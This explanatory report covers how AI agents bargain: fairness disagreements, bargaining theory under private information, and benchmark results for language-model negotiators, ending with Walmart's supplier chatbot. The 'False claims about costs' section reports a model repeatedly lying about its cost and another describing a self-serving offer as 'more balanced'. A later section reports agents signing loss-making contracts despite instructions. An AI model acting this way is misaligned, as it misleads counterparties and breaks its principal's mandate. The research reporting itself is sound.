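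It is less clear how much information about past rounds helps when a format becomes more valuable as more firms adopt it. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) studies such network effects. It cites earlier work on other games, where this information improved coordination between language models, although their choices still departed from equilibrium.

### Disagreement about what is fair

When the payoffs from the two formats are symmetric, a fair coin treats both firms alike. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines games with asymmetric payoffs, where fairness is harder to define. Suppose format A is worth 4 to the buyer and 1 to the supplier, format B is worth 2 to each, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Three common standards of fairness then lead to three different choices.

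| Standard | A (4, 1) | B (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |
| Highest payoff for the worse-off firm | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Largest product of the two payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin |

The first two standards also depend on the units used for payoffs. If the supplier's payoffs were doubled, A and B would tie on both standards, but the coin would still give the largest product.

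Suppose the buyer's agent chooses A because it gives the largest total payoff, and the supplier's agent chooses B because it is better for the worse-off firm. Both firms then get nothing, even though both agents are willing to cooperate and neither standard is biased toward the firm that uses it.

Retaliation can make the loss much larger. Suppose the firms have been using A every month, and the supplier's agent switches to B to even out the gains. The buyer's agent treats the switch as a breach and refuses to exchange files for the next three months. Both firms get nothing for four months. In that time, A would have given the buyer 16 and the supplier 4, and B would have given each of them 8. If the supplier's agent then treats the refusal as a breach and retaliates, the losses continue.

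Stastny and colleagues observed such failures in simulations with learning agents that were not language models. Agents trained separately cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided games, separately trained agents that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that did not share one did much worse. In a game about collecting coins, some agents punished partners that were merely following a different impartial standard.

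These failures can occur even if nobody has chosen a standard. One learning algorithm with no explicit standard reached different efficient outcomes in separate training runs, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. Language models may have a similar problem, since Affonso found that models from different providers split a surplus differently.

Some demands are too one-sided to reflect a disagreement about fairness. In another of Stastny and colleagues' examples, the two parties receive payoffs of 15 and 10 in one equilibrium, and 1 and 11 in the other. No standard that treats the parties alike would favor the second equilibrium, so an agent that insists on it is only pursuing its own principal's interest.

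### Accepting more than one standard

The firms could avoid the problem by agreeing on a standard before they deploy their agents. If they don't, Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a list of acceptable standards. When the other side does something unexpected, the agent checks whether a different standard explains it. If so, the agent picks again from its own list instead of retaliating. It punishes only what it still considers defection. In the simulations, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

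However, flexible agents are easier to exploit. If the buyer's agent accepts any of the three standards but the supplier's agent accepts only B, the one that favors the worse-off firm, they will settle on B. The buyer then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from A. That is still better than a mismatch, so an agent does better by being flexible when its partner is rigid. But each firm would prefer to be the rigid one, and if they insist on different standards, both get nothing. This is the same game of chicken that the firms played over minimum shares.

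If the payoffs are in money, a side payment can remove the disagreement in this example. The firms use A, and the buyer pays the supplier 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. This result is best by all three standards, and both firms do better than they would with B. But the agents can calculate the right payment only if they know what each format is worth to both firms. Stastny and colleagues assume that agents know each other's payoffs. In practice, the supplier could claim that A is worth less than 1 to it and ask for a larger payment.

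## Bargaining when each side hides its costs and values

The incentive to misstate what a deal is worth also affects ordinary sales. Suppose a machine is worth 600,000 euros to a buyer and costs a supplier 400,000 to build, and each agent knows only its own principal's figure. The buyer would gain nothing by paying the full 600,000, so its agent offers less. The supplier's agent asks for more than 400,000 for the same reason. Economists call this shading. If both agents shade too much, the buyer's offer stays below the supplier's asking price and the sale fails. The two sides lose a combined gain of 200,000 euros, even though each agent bargained sensibly given what it knew.

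### Sealed offers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models a buyer who hides its value and a supplier who hides its cost. The buyer submits a sealed bid and the supplier a sealed ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two, and otherwise there is no deal. In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the supplier's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, here in millions of euros.

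Suppose the supplier honestly asks for its cost. If the buyer raises its bid b by a tiny amount ε, it gains an extra chance ε of making a purchase worth v − b. But it also pays ε/2 more for any purchase it would have made anyway, which has probability b. The two effects balance when v − b = b/2, so even against an honest supplier, the buyer's best bid is 2v/3, or two-thirds of its value.

The supplier has the same incentive, so it shades too. In the linear equilibrium, where each offer is a straight-line function of the firm's own figure, the offers are:

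bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

Asks now start at 1/4, so the buyer's balance becomes v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the bid above. The supplier's ask follows in the same way. The bid reaches the ask only if:

v − c ≥ 1/4

The buyer bids about 483,000 for the machine and the supplier asks for about 517,000, so the sale fails. If the machine had cost 300,000 to build, the supplier would have asked for 450,000 and the firms would have traded at about 467,000.

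To find the total loss, let d be the gain from a sale, v − c. Its probability density is 1 − d between 0 and 1. If every profitable sale took place, the expected surplus would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In equilibrium, sales happen only when d is at least 1/4, so the integral starts at 1/4 and equals 9/64. This is about 84% of 1/6, so about 16% of the possible surplus is lost.

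The firms miss 44% of profitable sales but lose only 16% of the surplus, because the sales they miss would have produced small gains. The average gain is 0.5 in a completed sale and about 0.12 in a missed one. A procurement department that measured the loss by counting failed negotiations would therefore overestimate it. A fixed price of 0.5 that either firm could refuse would remove any reason to shade their offers, but it would realize only 75% of the surplus, compared with 84% under bargaining.

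### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Could a better procedure complete every profitable sale? Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the sale takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the supplier's cost, and never when the cost is higher.
- Incentive compatibility: each firm does best to report its true figure if the other does.
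- Individual rationality: each firm, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- Budget balance: the supplier receives what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.

The theorem assumes that the two figures are independent and that each could fall anywhere in its range. The ranges must overlap, so that neither firm can be sure in advance that a profitable price exists. Both firms must also be risk-neutral.

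The theorem requires incentive compatibility, but it can still apply when negotiators shade their figures. For any way of bargaining, one could write a program that takes each firm's true figures as input and then bargains for both firms exactly as they would have done. A firm has no reason to lie to this program, because the program already shades on its behalf. This argument, the revelation principle, extends the theorem to any bargaining procedure in which both sides play equilibrium strategies, including a long exchange of messages between highly capable AI agents.

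*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives an intuitive version of the proof. A firm does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other firm reports, if it receives the entire gain from the sale. A platform could arrange this for both firms by charging the buyer the supplier's reported cost and paying the supplier the buyer's reported value. For the machine, the buyer would pay 400,000 and the supplier would receive 600,000. Each firm would gain 200,000, but the sale creates only 200,000 in total, so the platform would have to add the other 200,000.

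Any entry fee the platform charged to recover the money would drive away a buyer with a value of 0 or a supplier with a cost of 1, because neither expects a gain. Other payment rules do not help, because every efficient procedure that makes honesty each firm's best strategy gives that firm the same expected gain, apart from a fixed fee. In the uniform example, the smallest subsidy that would complete every profitable sale is 1/6, over six times the surplus lost to shading.

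Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no procedure without a subsidy can beat the 84% of possible gains that sealed offers realize in this example. The best feasible procedure can realize a smaller share under other distributions of costs and values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that this share is always at least half, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

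The 84% figure depends on the firms ending negotiations when their offers do not meet. In equilibrium, each firm can work out the other's reservation value from its offer, so after the machine sale fails, both know that they have given up 200,000. They would be tempted to try again. The theorem still applies with a second round, though, because firms that expect one will take it into account in their first offers. They may also refuse early offers to show that their reservation values are strong, which takes up both sides' time.

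### When private information does less harm, or more

The theorem's conditions do not always hold. If the supplier's cost is known to be between 40 and 60 and the buyer's value between 70 and 100, both gain from trading at 65. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible if the two figures are correlated, as they might be when both depend on the price of steel. It may also be possible if the firms know each other's values and are uncertain only about how long the other can wait. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible when the price a party will pay depends on its wealth, which the original theorem rules out.

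Hidden quality makes bargaining even harder. Suppose a used machine is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its quality. If its value to the seller is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller will accept a price p only when that value is less than p. Such machines are worth an average of p/2 to the seller and 0.75p to the buyer, so the buyer loses on average at any price. No voluntary procedure can produce any trade here, even though every sale could benefit both sides. Trade is fully efficient only if the machine is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

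Competition reduces the loss from shading, where buyers understate their values and sellers overstate their costs. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of that number, so doubling both groups cuts it to about a quarter. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a procedure by the economist McAfee that makes honesty each trader's best strategy and needs no subsidy, though it may drop the least valuable trade. Losing that trade matters little in a market with 50 trades, but a buyer and a supplier negotiating alone could lose their only one.

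### How AI agents bargain with private values

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade. Researchers need to compare different bargainers that have the same information to judge how much of such a loss is avoidable.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining with private values, using 216 people, two language models and a program written for the task. Three players each started with ten chips of every color and took turns proposing swaps. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and one dollar for the other colors. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest gain that would have left nobody worse off.

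With three colors, people achieved 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42% to 45% across versions of the game. The purpose-built Bayesian agents, which updated their estimates of the others' values after every response, achieved 74% to 80%.

No group could be expected to reach 100%, because the maximum assumes full information. But private information limited the Bayesian agents in the same way as the others, so it cannot explain the whole gap between 62% and 80%. The Bayesian agents did have the advantage of playing only with copies of themselves, which accepted any swap that benefited them. They made demanding proposals that were often rejected, but they learned more about the other players' values from each rejection.

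The language models instead usually offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. GPT-4o therefore matched people's overall result while bargaining in a way that a demanding opponent could exploit, although Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Both language models date from 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

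*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which models negotiate a price with a program that follows fixed rules. The program's reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the model. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no profitable price.

When a profitable price existed, all the models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal more than 93% of the time. Their shares of the surplus varied much more, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which had the highest deal rate, to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a deal went through, the other side got whatever the model did not capture, so the scores mostly measure who got the better price, not how much value both sides lost. The high deal rates do not contradict the theorem, because the program moved toward its reservation value by rule,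 while a firm free to choose its strategy might have held out.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better information helped the models. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that an ideal statistician would have assigned to the program's hidden characteristics closed only 1% of the gap between the model and the best possible strategy. Revealing the actual characteristics closed the whole gap. Neither made much difference for GPT-4o-mini.

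All 13 models also captured less surplus when the tone of the program's messages gave real clues to its stance than when it gave none. This was apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much and threatening ones disrupted their bargaining.

### What happens when both sides know more

TERMS-Bench reveals information to one side only. If both sides learn each other's figures, each can more easily find a good deal but can also see how much more it might demand. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models in three kinds of market. In the main experiments, copies of one model filled every role, and each agent was instructed to maximize its own gain. The researchers varied only what the agents knew about one another.

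| Market | Least information | Coarse information adds | Full information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade: two agents swap units of two goods | Own values | Which good the other values more | The other's exact values |
| Bargaining: a buyer and a seller agree on a price | Own value or cost, and the range of possible figures | Whether a profitable price exists | The other's exact figure |
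| Double auction: three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact figures |

Full disclosure hurt performance most in the double auction, which uses Chatterjee and Samuelson's midpoint rule with three firms on each side. Compared with coarse information, it reduced Claude Opus 5.5's realized gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse, although Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%.

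Erdogan and colleagues distinguish between finding good trades and completing them. In the auction, software paired the highest bidder with the lowest asker, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If every profitable pair had traded regardless of the prices submitted, the gains would have been above 99% of the maximum for every model, so the agents' prices matched the right buyers with the right sellers. But with full information, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one, so more bids fell short of the asks.

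The agents knew every figure, so private information cannot explain these failures. They look more like the impasses in the game of minimum shares, because a sealed price is also a demand that neither side can revise. The results fit this explanation. Nine models lost gains in auctions where even the least valuable efficient trade had a wide margin, which left plenty to claim. Where that margin was narrow, several models completed more trades with full information than with coarse information.

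In resource trade, the effect of full disclosure depended on the model. It reduced GPT-6 Sol's realized gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. Sonnet 5 found better trades when it knew the exact values. GPT-6 Sol already did nearly as well as it could with the ranking, and the extra detail led it to make more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and reduced the first agent's by 22.5 points.

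With ten goods instead of two, far more swaps were possible, and nine of the ten models did better with full information than with coarse information. GPT-5.1's realized gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Conversation could partly replace disclosure. When GPT-5.1's agents knew only their own values, extending their talks from two messages to twelve raised realized gains by 30.6 percentage points. With full information, the longer talks added only 2.8 points.

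Erdogan and colleagues score bargaining results for both agreement and balance. An even split scores 1, a lopsided split scores less, and an impasse scores 0. In talks of up to six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but its average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Full disclosure improved efficiency by eliminating missed deals, but it made the division much less equal.

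GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in talks of up to four messages. Its agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 (a split of about 70–30) to 0.24 (about 94–6).

The side that made the first offer usually benefited. When there was time for only one offer and one response, GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first got 68.8% of the surplus with coarse information and 97.3% with full information. When the buyer moved first, the seller got 27.4% with coarse information and 0.4% with full information. A hidden reservation value (the worst price a party would accept) thus protects a party that can only accept or refuse, because the proposer does not know how much it can demand. Longer talks made the division more even for several models, though much less for Grok 4.7.

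Some of these effects also appeared between different models. Erdogan and colleagues tested six pairings, and all did worse with full disclosure in the auctions. In bargaining, all six scored better with full disclosure when the surplus was small, but the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored worse with it when the surplus was large. The exact percentages could change with another setup, since the researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting and did not measure how much a model's answers varied when the same market was repeated.

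### False claims about costs

An agent that wants a better price can also misstate its cost. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4. Neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26, all above the seller's cost. The seller asked for 45 and then 34, claiming each time that the buyer's offer was below its cost.

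In its private reasoning, the seller noted that a price of 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 but that it should push for more. The buyer concluded from the seller's claims that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and offered 26, which would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. The seller could now only accept or reject. It rejected the offer, again claiming that 26 was below its cost, and both got nothing.

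Exaggerating the cost earlier in the talks was an ordinary bargaining tactic, and the buyer raised its offer afterward. The final rejection was an error, because the seller had nothing left to gain by keeping up the claim. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the false claim persuaded the buyer or that the model intended to deceive. They also selected this single case, so it does not show how often such claims prevent a deal.

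Agents sometimes corrected each other's misleading claims. In a negotiation with full information, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on more even terms. In another case, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed. A Gemini agent disputed this and obtained a trade that maximized their total gain.

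### What a procurement platform could disclose

To help agents reach deals through disclosure, a platform would need accurate figures. Erdogan and colleagues could disclose true values because they had set them. A real platform has only what firms report, and if those reports affect the price, firms will shade them just as they shade their offers. The platform's rules are then another bargaining procedure, subject to the same theorem. To do better, the platform would need a way to verify the figures, such as access to audited costs.

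Once both firms' figures are verified, the least that could be disclosed is whether a price profitable to both exists. The firms can stop at once if there is no such price, but otherwise they still have to find one. In the bargaining experiments, coarse information meant telling the agents only whether such a price existed, and GPT-5.1 still failed to agree in 30% of its four-message talks.

Learning that a deal is possible also tells each side something about the other's figure. In the uniform example, a supplier with a cost of 0.4 that learns this should raise its average estimate of the buyer's value from 0.5 to 0.7, so it may ask for a higher price. If it could resubmit with different costs, it could narrow the buyer's value to about a thousandth of the original range with ten answers. The platform would therefore have to limit how often a firm can ask.

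Sharing a ranking of priorities suits contracts with several terms. A supplier that learns the buyer cares more about delivery time than about payment dates can offer faster delivery in return for earlier payment, without knowing how much the buyer would pay for either. With two goods, rankings were enough for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 to realize more than 97% of the possible gains. But weaker negotiators did better with exact values, as did nearly all the models with ten goods. A platform that discloses only rankings could therefore leave agents unable to find the best package in a complicated contract.

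Exact figures help most when the contract is complicated or the surplus is small, because only a narrow range of prices will work. They do more harm when the surplus is large and agents get only one sealed offer. A supplier that reveals its cost this year also cannot hide it next year, and rival suppliers that see one another's costs may find it easier to keep prices high. If only one side receives the figures, it may use them to take a larger share. In auctions with four of the models, sellers' share of the gains fell when only buyers had exact figures and rose when only sellers did. A platform could instead give the figures to a neutral mediator, or disclose them only when the surplus is small. But firms that knew the second rule could infer from withheld figures that the surplus was large.

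## Delay and loss-making contracts in automated procurement

Firms that submit sealed offers get one chance to agree, but most procurement talks go back and forth. Two firms that reach a deal can still lose value by agreeing late or by signing a contract that costs one of them money, and a count of completed deals would not show either problem.

### Alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of such talks in 1982. A buyer proposes how to split a surplus, and the supplier accepts or refuses. If the supplier refuses, it makes the next proposal, and the two firms alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies a firm's payoff by its discount factor (d1 for the buyer and d2 for the supplier), which is higher for a more patient firm.

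Let x be the share the buyer keeps when it proposes, and y the share the supplier keeps when it proposes. A supplier that refuses can get y one round later, which is worth d2·y now. The buyer therefore offers exactly that much, and the supplier does the same on its turn:

1 − x = d2·y

1 − y = d1·x

Combining the two gives x = 1 − d2(1 − d1·x), so the first proposer's share is:

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

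Suppose the surplus is 100,000 euros, the buyer's discount factor is 0.9, and the supplier's is only 0.4 because it needs cash quickly. The buyer's share is 0.6/0.64, so it keeps 93,750 euros and offers 6,250. The supplier could refuse and keep 15,625 in the next round, but that is worth only 0.4 × 15,625 = 6,250 to it now, so it accepts. If both firms had a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer would keep about 53% of the surplus.

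The firms agree in the first round because the buyer can work out the least the supplier will accept, and waiting would only shrink what they divide. But a supplier that doesn't know how much the buyer can sell cannot work out which terms the buyer will accept. It may open with terms that suit only a buyer with high demand, and treat a refusal as a sign that demand is low. The refusal is convincing because a buyer with high demand gains more from the deal and so loses more by waiting. Some delay can therefore be rational for both firms.

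### Negotiating over quantity and payment

Liang and Xu tested language models in a game of this kind. The supplier makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both firms earn nothing if they fail to agree. The surplus is largest if the buyer orders the average demand, because each unsold unit or missed sale loses 30. By this calculation, the firms have about 2,160 to divide when demand is high and 960 when it is low.

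The buyer and supplier both know that a profitable deal exists, unlike the firms in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Fully rational negotiators would agree in the first round if the buyer made the first offer. If the supplier made it, a buyer with high demand would accept at once, and a buyer with low demand would make a counteroffer that the supplier would accept in round two. On average, they would reach agreement in 1.25 rounds.

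The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and a previous-generation baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, copies of the same model played both sides. The rest of the 9,840 negotiations paired different models or changed the setup. The table gives the main results, with surplus as a share of the largest possible surplus.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
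|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

Impasses accounted for a loss of about 1% of the possible surplus, and delay for 21% to 34%, depending on the discount factors. The flagship models found the best contracts but took the longest, so they did no better than the baseline models once delay was counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, settled in 2.45 rounds and kept 79% of the surplus after delay, while Qwen3-Max, a flagship, took 3.75 rounds and kept 51%. Results also varied widely within each tier.

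Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds partly to the suppliers' opening offers. When suppliers opened, they proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two best orders, which suits neither type of buyer. However, the talks took almost exactly as long when buyers opened, even though the quantities they first proposed were close to the best ones. Much of the delay therefore probably came from haggling over the payment.

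Holding out can also benefit one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the two swapped roles, and the seller's average profit was 931 instead of 680. A firm that loses 10% per round would lose only about 4% from the extra delay.

### What a round of delay costs

The loss from delay depends on the agents' discount factors, which Liang and Xu set between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. When both factors were 0.9, the agents took 3.39 rounds, about two more than the benchmark. With those factors, two extra rounds reduce the value of a 1 million euro surplus by roughly 200,000 euros.

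But AI agents can complete a round in seconds. A firm that values a payoff a year away at 90% of one today loses about 20 cents for each minute that a payoff of 1 million euros is delayed. If a round took a minute, the extra rounds would cost the firm less than 50 cents. Even if each round took a week because a manager had to approve every offer, the extra rounds would cost only about 4,300 euros.

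A loss of 10% per round needs some other cause, such as a seasonal product that must reach shops by a certain date. It could also represent a 10% chance in each round that the talks break down. Liang and Xu mention this interpretation but don't rely on it, and they describe the discounted results as a stress test. The range of 21–34% therefore shows what slow bargaining would cost if rounds were expensive, not what firms lose now. When discounting was removed from the instructions, the agents took even longer, 4.02 rounds, and the contracts were about as good as before.

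Patience still affects how the firms split the surplus when rounds are fast. As rounds get shorter, both discount factors approach 1, and the first proposer's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 is the first proposer's annual cost of waiting and r2 is the other firm's. If waiting costs the buyer 5% a year and the supplier 10%, the buyer gets about two-thirds of the surplus when rounds are very short.

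### Contracts that lose money

Suppose a supplier's agent offers 60 units at 45 each, halfway between the production cost of 30 and the retail price of 60. A buyer's agent might multiply the 60 units by the retail price, expect revenue of 3,600, and agree to pay 2,700. If demand averages only 40 units, the expected revenue is about 2,395, and the buyer loses about 305 on average.

Most of the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu found resemble this one. In 79% of them, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, and in the rest the supplier sold below cost. The supplier's calculation is easier because it only needs to compare the payment with its cost. The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, so each of these contracts also broke the mandate.

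Two models that do not reason at length before answering accounted for nearly all the loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations produced one 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that does reason at length. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the oldest models tested, so reasoning may not be the only explanation for the difference.

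The flagship models signed no loss-making contracts when they faced copies of themselves. When flagships from different companies met, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. At that rate, a firm running 2,000 negotiations at once would expect about four such contracts.

The experiment deliberately left out the safeguards that companies use with such agents, including cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off. The 19.2% is therefore the rate at which unsupervised weak models accept loss-making contracts, and a working procurement system should sign far fewer. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks every contract's profit for both parties. This takes simple arithmetic for the supplier but requires a demand forecast for the buyer, and an inaccurate forecast would let loss-making contracts through.

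### Which side gets the larger share

When copies of one model bargained with each other, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The next table shows the buyer's share for every pairing of the three flagships. It combines Liang and Xu's results for copies and mixed pairs. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from their other figures.

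| Buyer's model | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini 3 Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer, but as a buyer it got a larger share than Gemini 3 Pro against every seller. Liang and Xu single out Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairs, where it averaged 67% as a buyer. That average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max as the seller, whereas Qwen3-Max's own average does not, because a model does not face itself in mixed pairs.

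A firm should therefore test a model in the role it will play and against the models it is likely to meet. Among models from the same company, capability is a useful guide to how well they bargain. GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, much as the stronger Claude model did in Project Deal. Capability is a less reliable guide across companies, since Qwen3-Max is a flagship model and still did poorly as a seller.

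Removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers did not eliminate these differences, so they must come partly from how the models choose and judge offers, not only from how persuasively they write.

### Patience as a setting

In Liang and Xu's main experiment, each agent's instructions gave both agents' discount factors as numbers. These factors shifted the split of the surplus in the direction theory predicts, but less strongly. When the supplier was much more patient, buyers got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers got 71% instead of the predicted 91%.

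A firm can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. Liang and Xu tested this by varying one side's discount factor while holding the other's at 0.9. They then calculated what each result was worth to a firm with a given true cost of delay.

If the firm's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers when their instructions gave that figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the instructions understated the firm's patience. This contradicts the formula, in which impatience weakens a bargainer. Impatient buyers may have done better because they settled sooner. If the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when the instructions exaggerated it to 0.9.

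These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of three settings after seeing the results. The exercise also resembles strategic delegation, since the other side could see the setting and respond to it. If both firms exaggerated their patience, their agents might hold out longer against each other. Liang and Xu leave that case to later work.

### Agents that are eager to agree

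Language models may be too willing to settle. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had models negotiate a wholesale price and an order quantity, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on human negotiators. The models were more inclined than the people to reach agreement, which made the supply chain more efficient but potentially divided the gains less equally.

The researchers explain the difference in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (2026), a summary published by the logistics company Mecalux. They think the models short-sightedly treat any deal as better than none, perhaps because their training rewards cooperative answers. The models bargained less efficiently when suppliers' costs were hidden than when both sides knew them.

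A supplier could improve its results by overstating its costs to its own agent, at the retailer's expense and with some loss of total surplus. In effect, this gives the agent a tougher reservation value than the supplier's own, at the risk of losing some profitable deals.

Liang and Xu's agents bargained more slowly than perfectly rational negotiators would, but they nearly always reached a deal, so they could be both slow and eager to agree. The study did not compare them with people, and neither experiment shows that AI agents take longer than human buyers and suppliers.

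A third test produced many more impasses. In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) had five models bargain over prices in 111 tasks, from used phones to the sale of a business. Each model played both buyer and seller, and both sides had private limits. Talks lasted at most 20 rounds, with a message from each side in every round.

| Model | Deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 3.7 |
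| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 15.0 |

Here the stronger models finished sooner, the opposite of Liang and Xu's result. This is partly because the averages include failed talks, all of which ran to the limit. If each failure lasted 20 rounds, Qwen3-14B's successful talks took about 4.6 rounds, roughly the same as Gemini 3 Flash's. Llama 3.1 8B's took about 10, so it was slow even when it succeeded. Weak models can therefore fail either by accepting a bad contract quickly or by never settling.

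In over 40% of the failed talks for both Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two sides came within five units of each other's price, a very small gap on products worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. A firm could instruct its agent to split any remaining gap below a small amount, since an opponent that exploited the rule would gain little.

All five models scored higher as sellers than as buyers when they faced one another. GPT-5.2 also did better as the seller when it played itself. Its sellers got roughly 70% of the surplus, as calculated from Liu and colleagues' scoring formula, compared with 62% in Liang and Xu's earlier experiment. The Qwen models are less consistent. Qwen3-14B did much better as a seller than as a buyer, but Qwen3-Max was a weak seller in Liang and Xu's experiment. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so small differences between models may be due to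 chance.

### Walmart's negotiations with small suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and cannot assign a human buyer to negotiate with each one. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes how Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum, which sells negotiating software, to negotiate with some of the smaller suppliers. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, ran the project at Walmart, so the account is not fully independent.

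The three-month pilot began in Canada in 2021 and covered things that Walmart uses itself, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot asked for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer a notice period before Walmart ended the contract, or a chance to sell Walmart more. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% of the spending involved. After it extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate was 68% and the average saving 3%.

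Comparing the 64% rate with the 98.9% in Liang and Xu's simulations is misleading. An impasse in the simulations left both firms with nothing. Walmart was mostly renegotiating existing contracts, so a supplier that refused could presumably keep its old terms, which may sometimes have been the best terms for both firms. The pilot also had no comparison group of similar suppliers that dealt with human buyers.

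MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports higher savings of 7% to 10% from Walmart's chatbot after Walmart expanded its use to mid-sized suppliers. It also reports savings of 7% to 8% on $1 billion of annual spending at the shipping company Maersk. That figure includes online auctions where suppliers bid against each other, so it does not measure how well a chatbot bargains.

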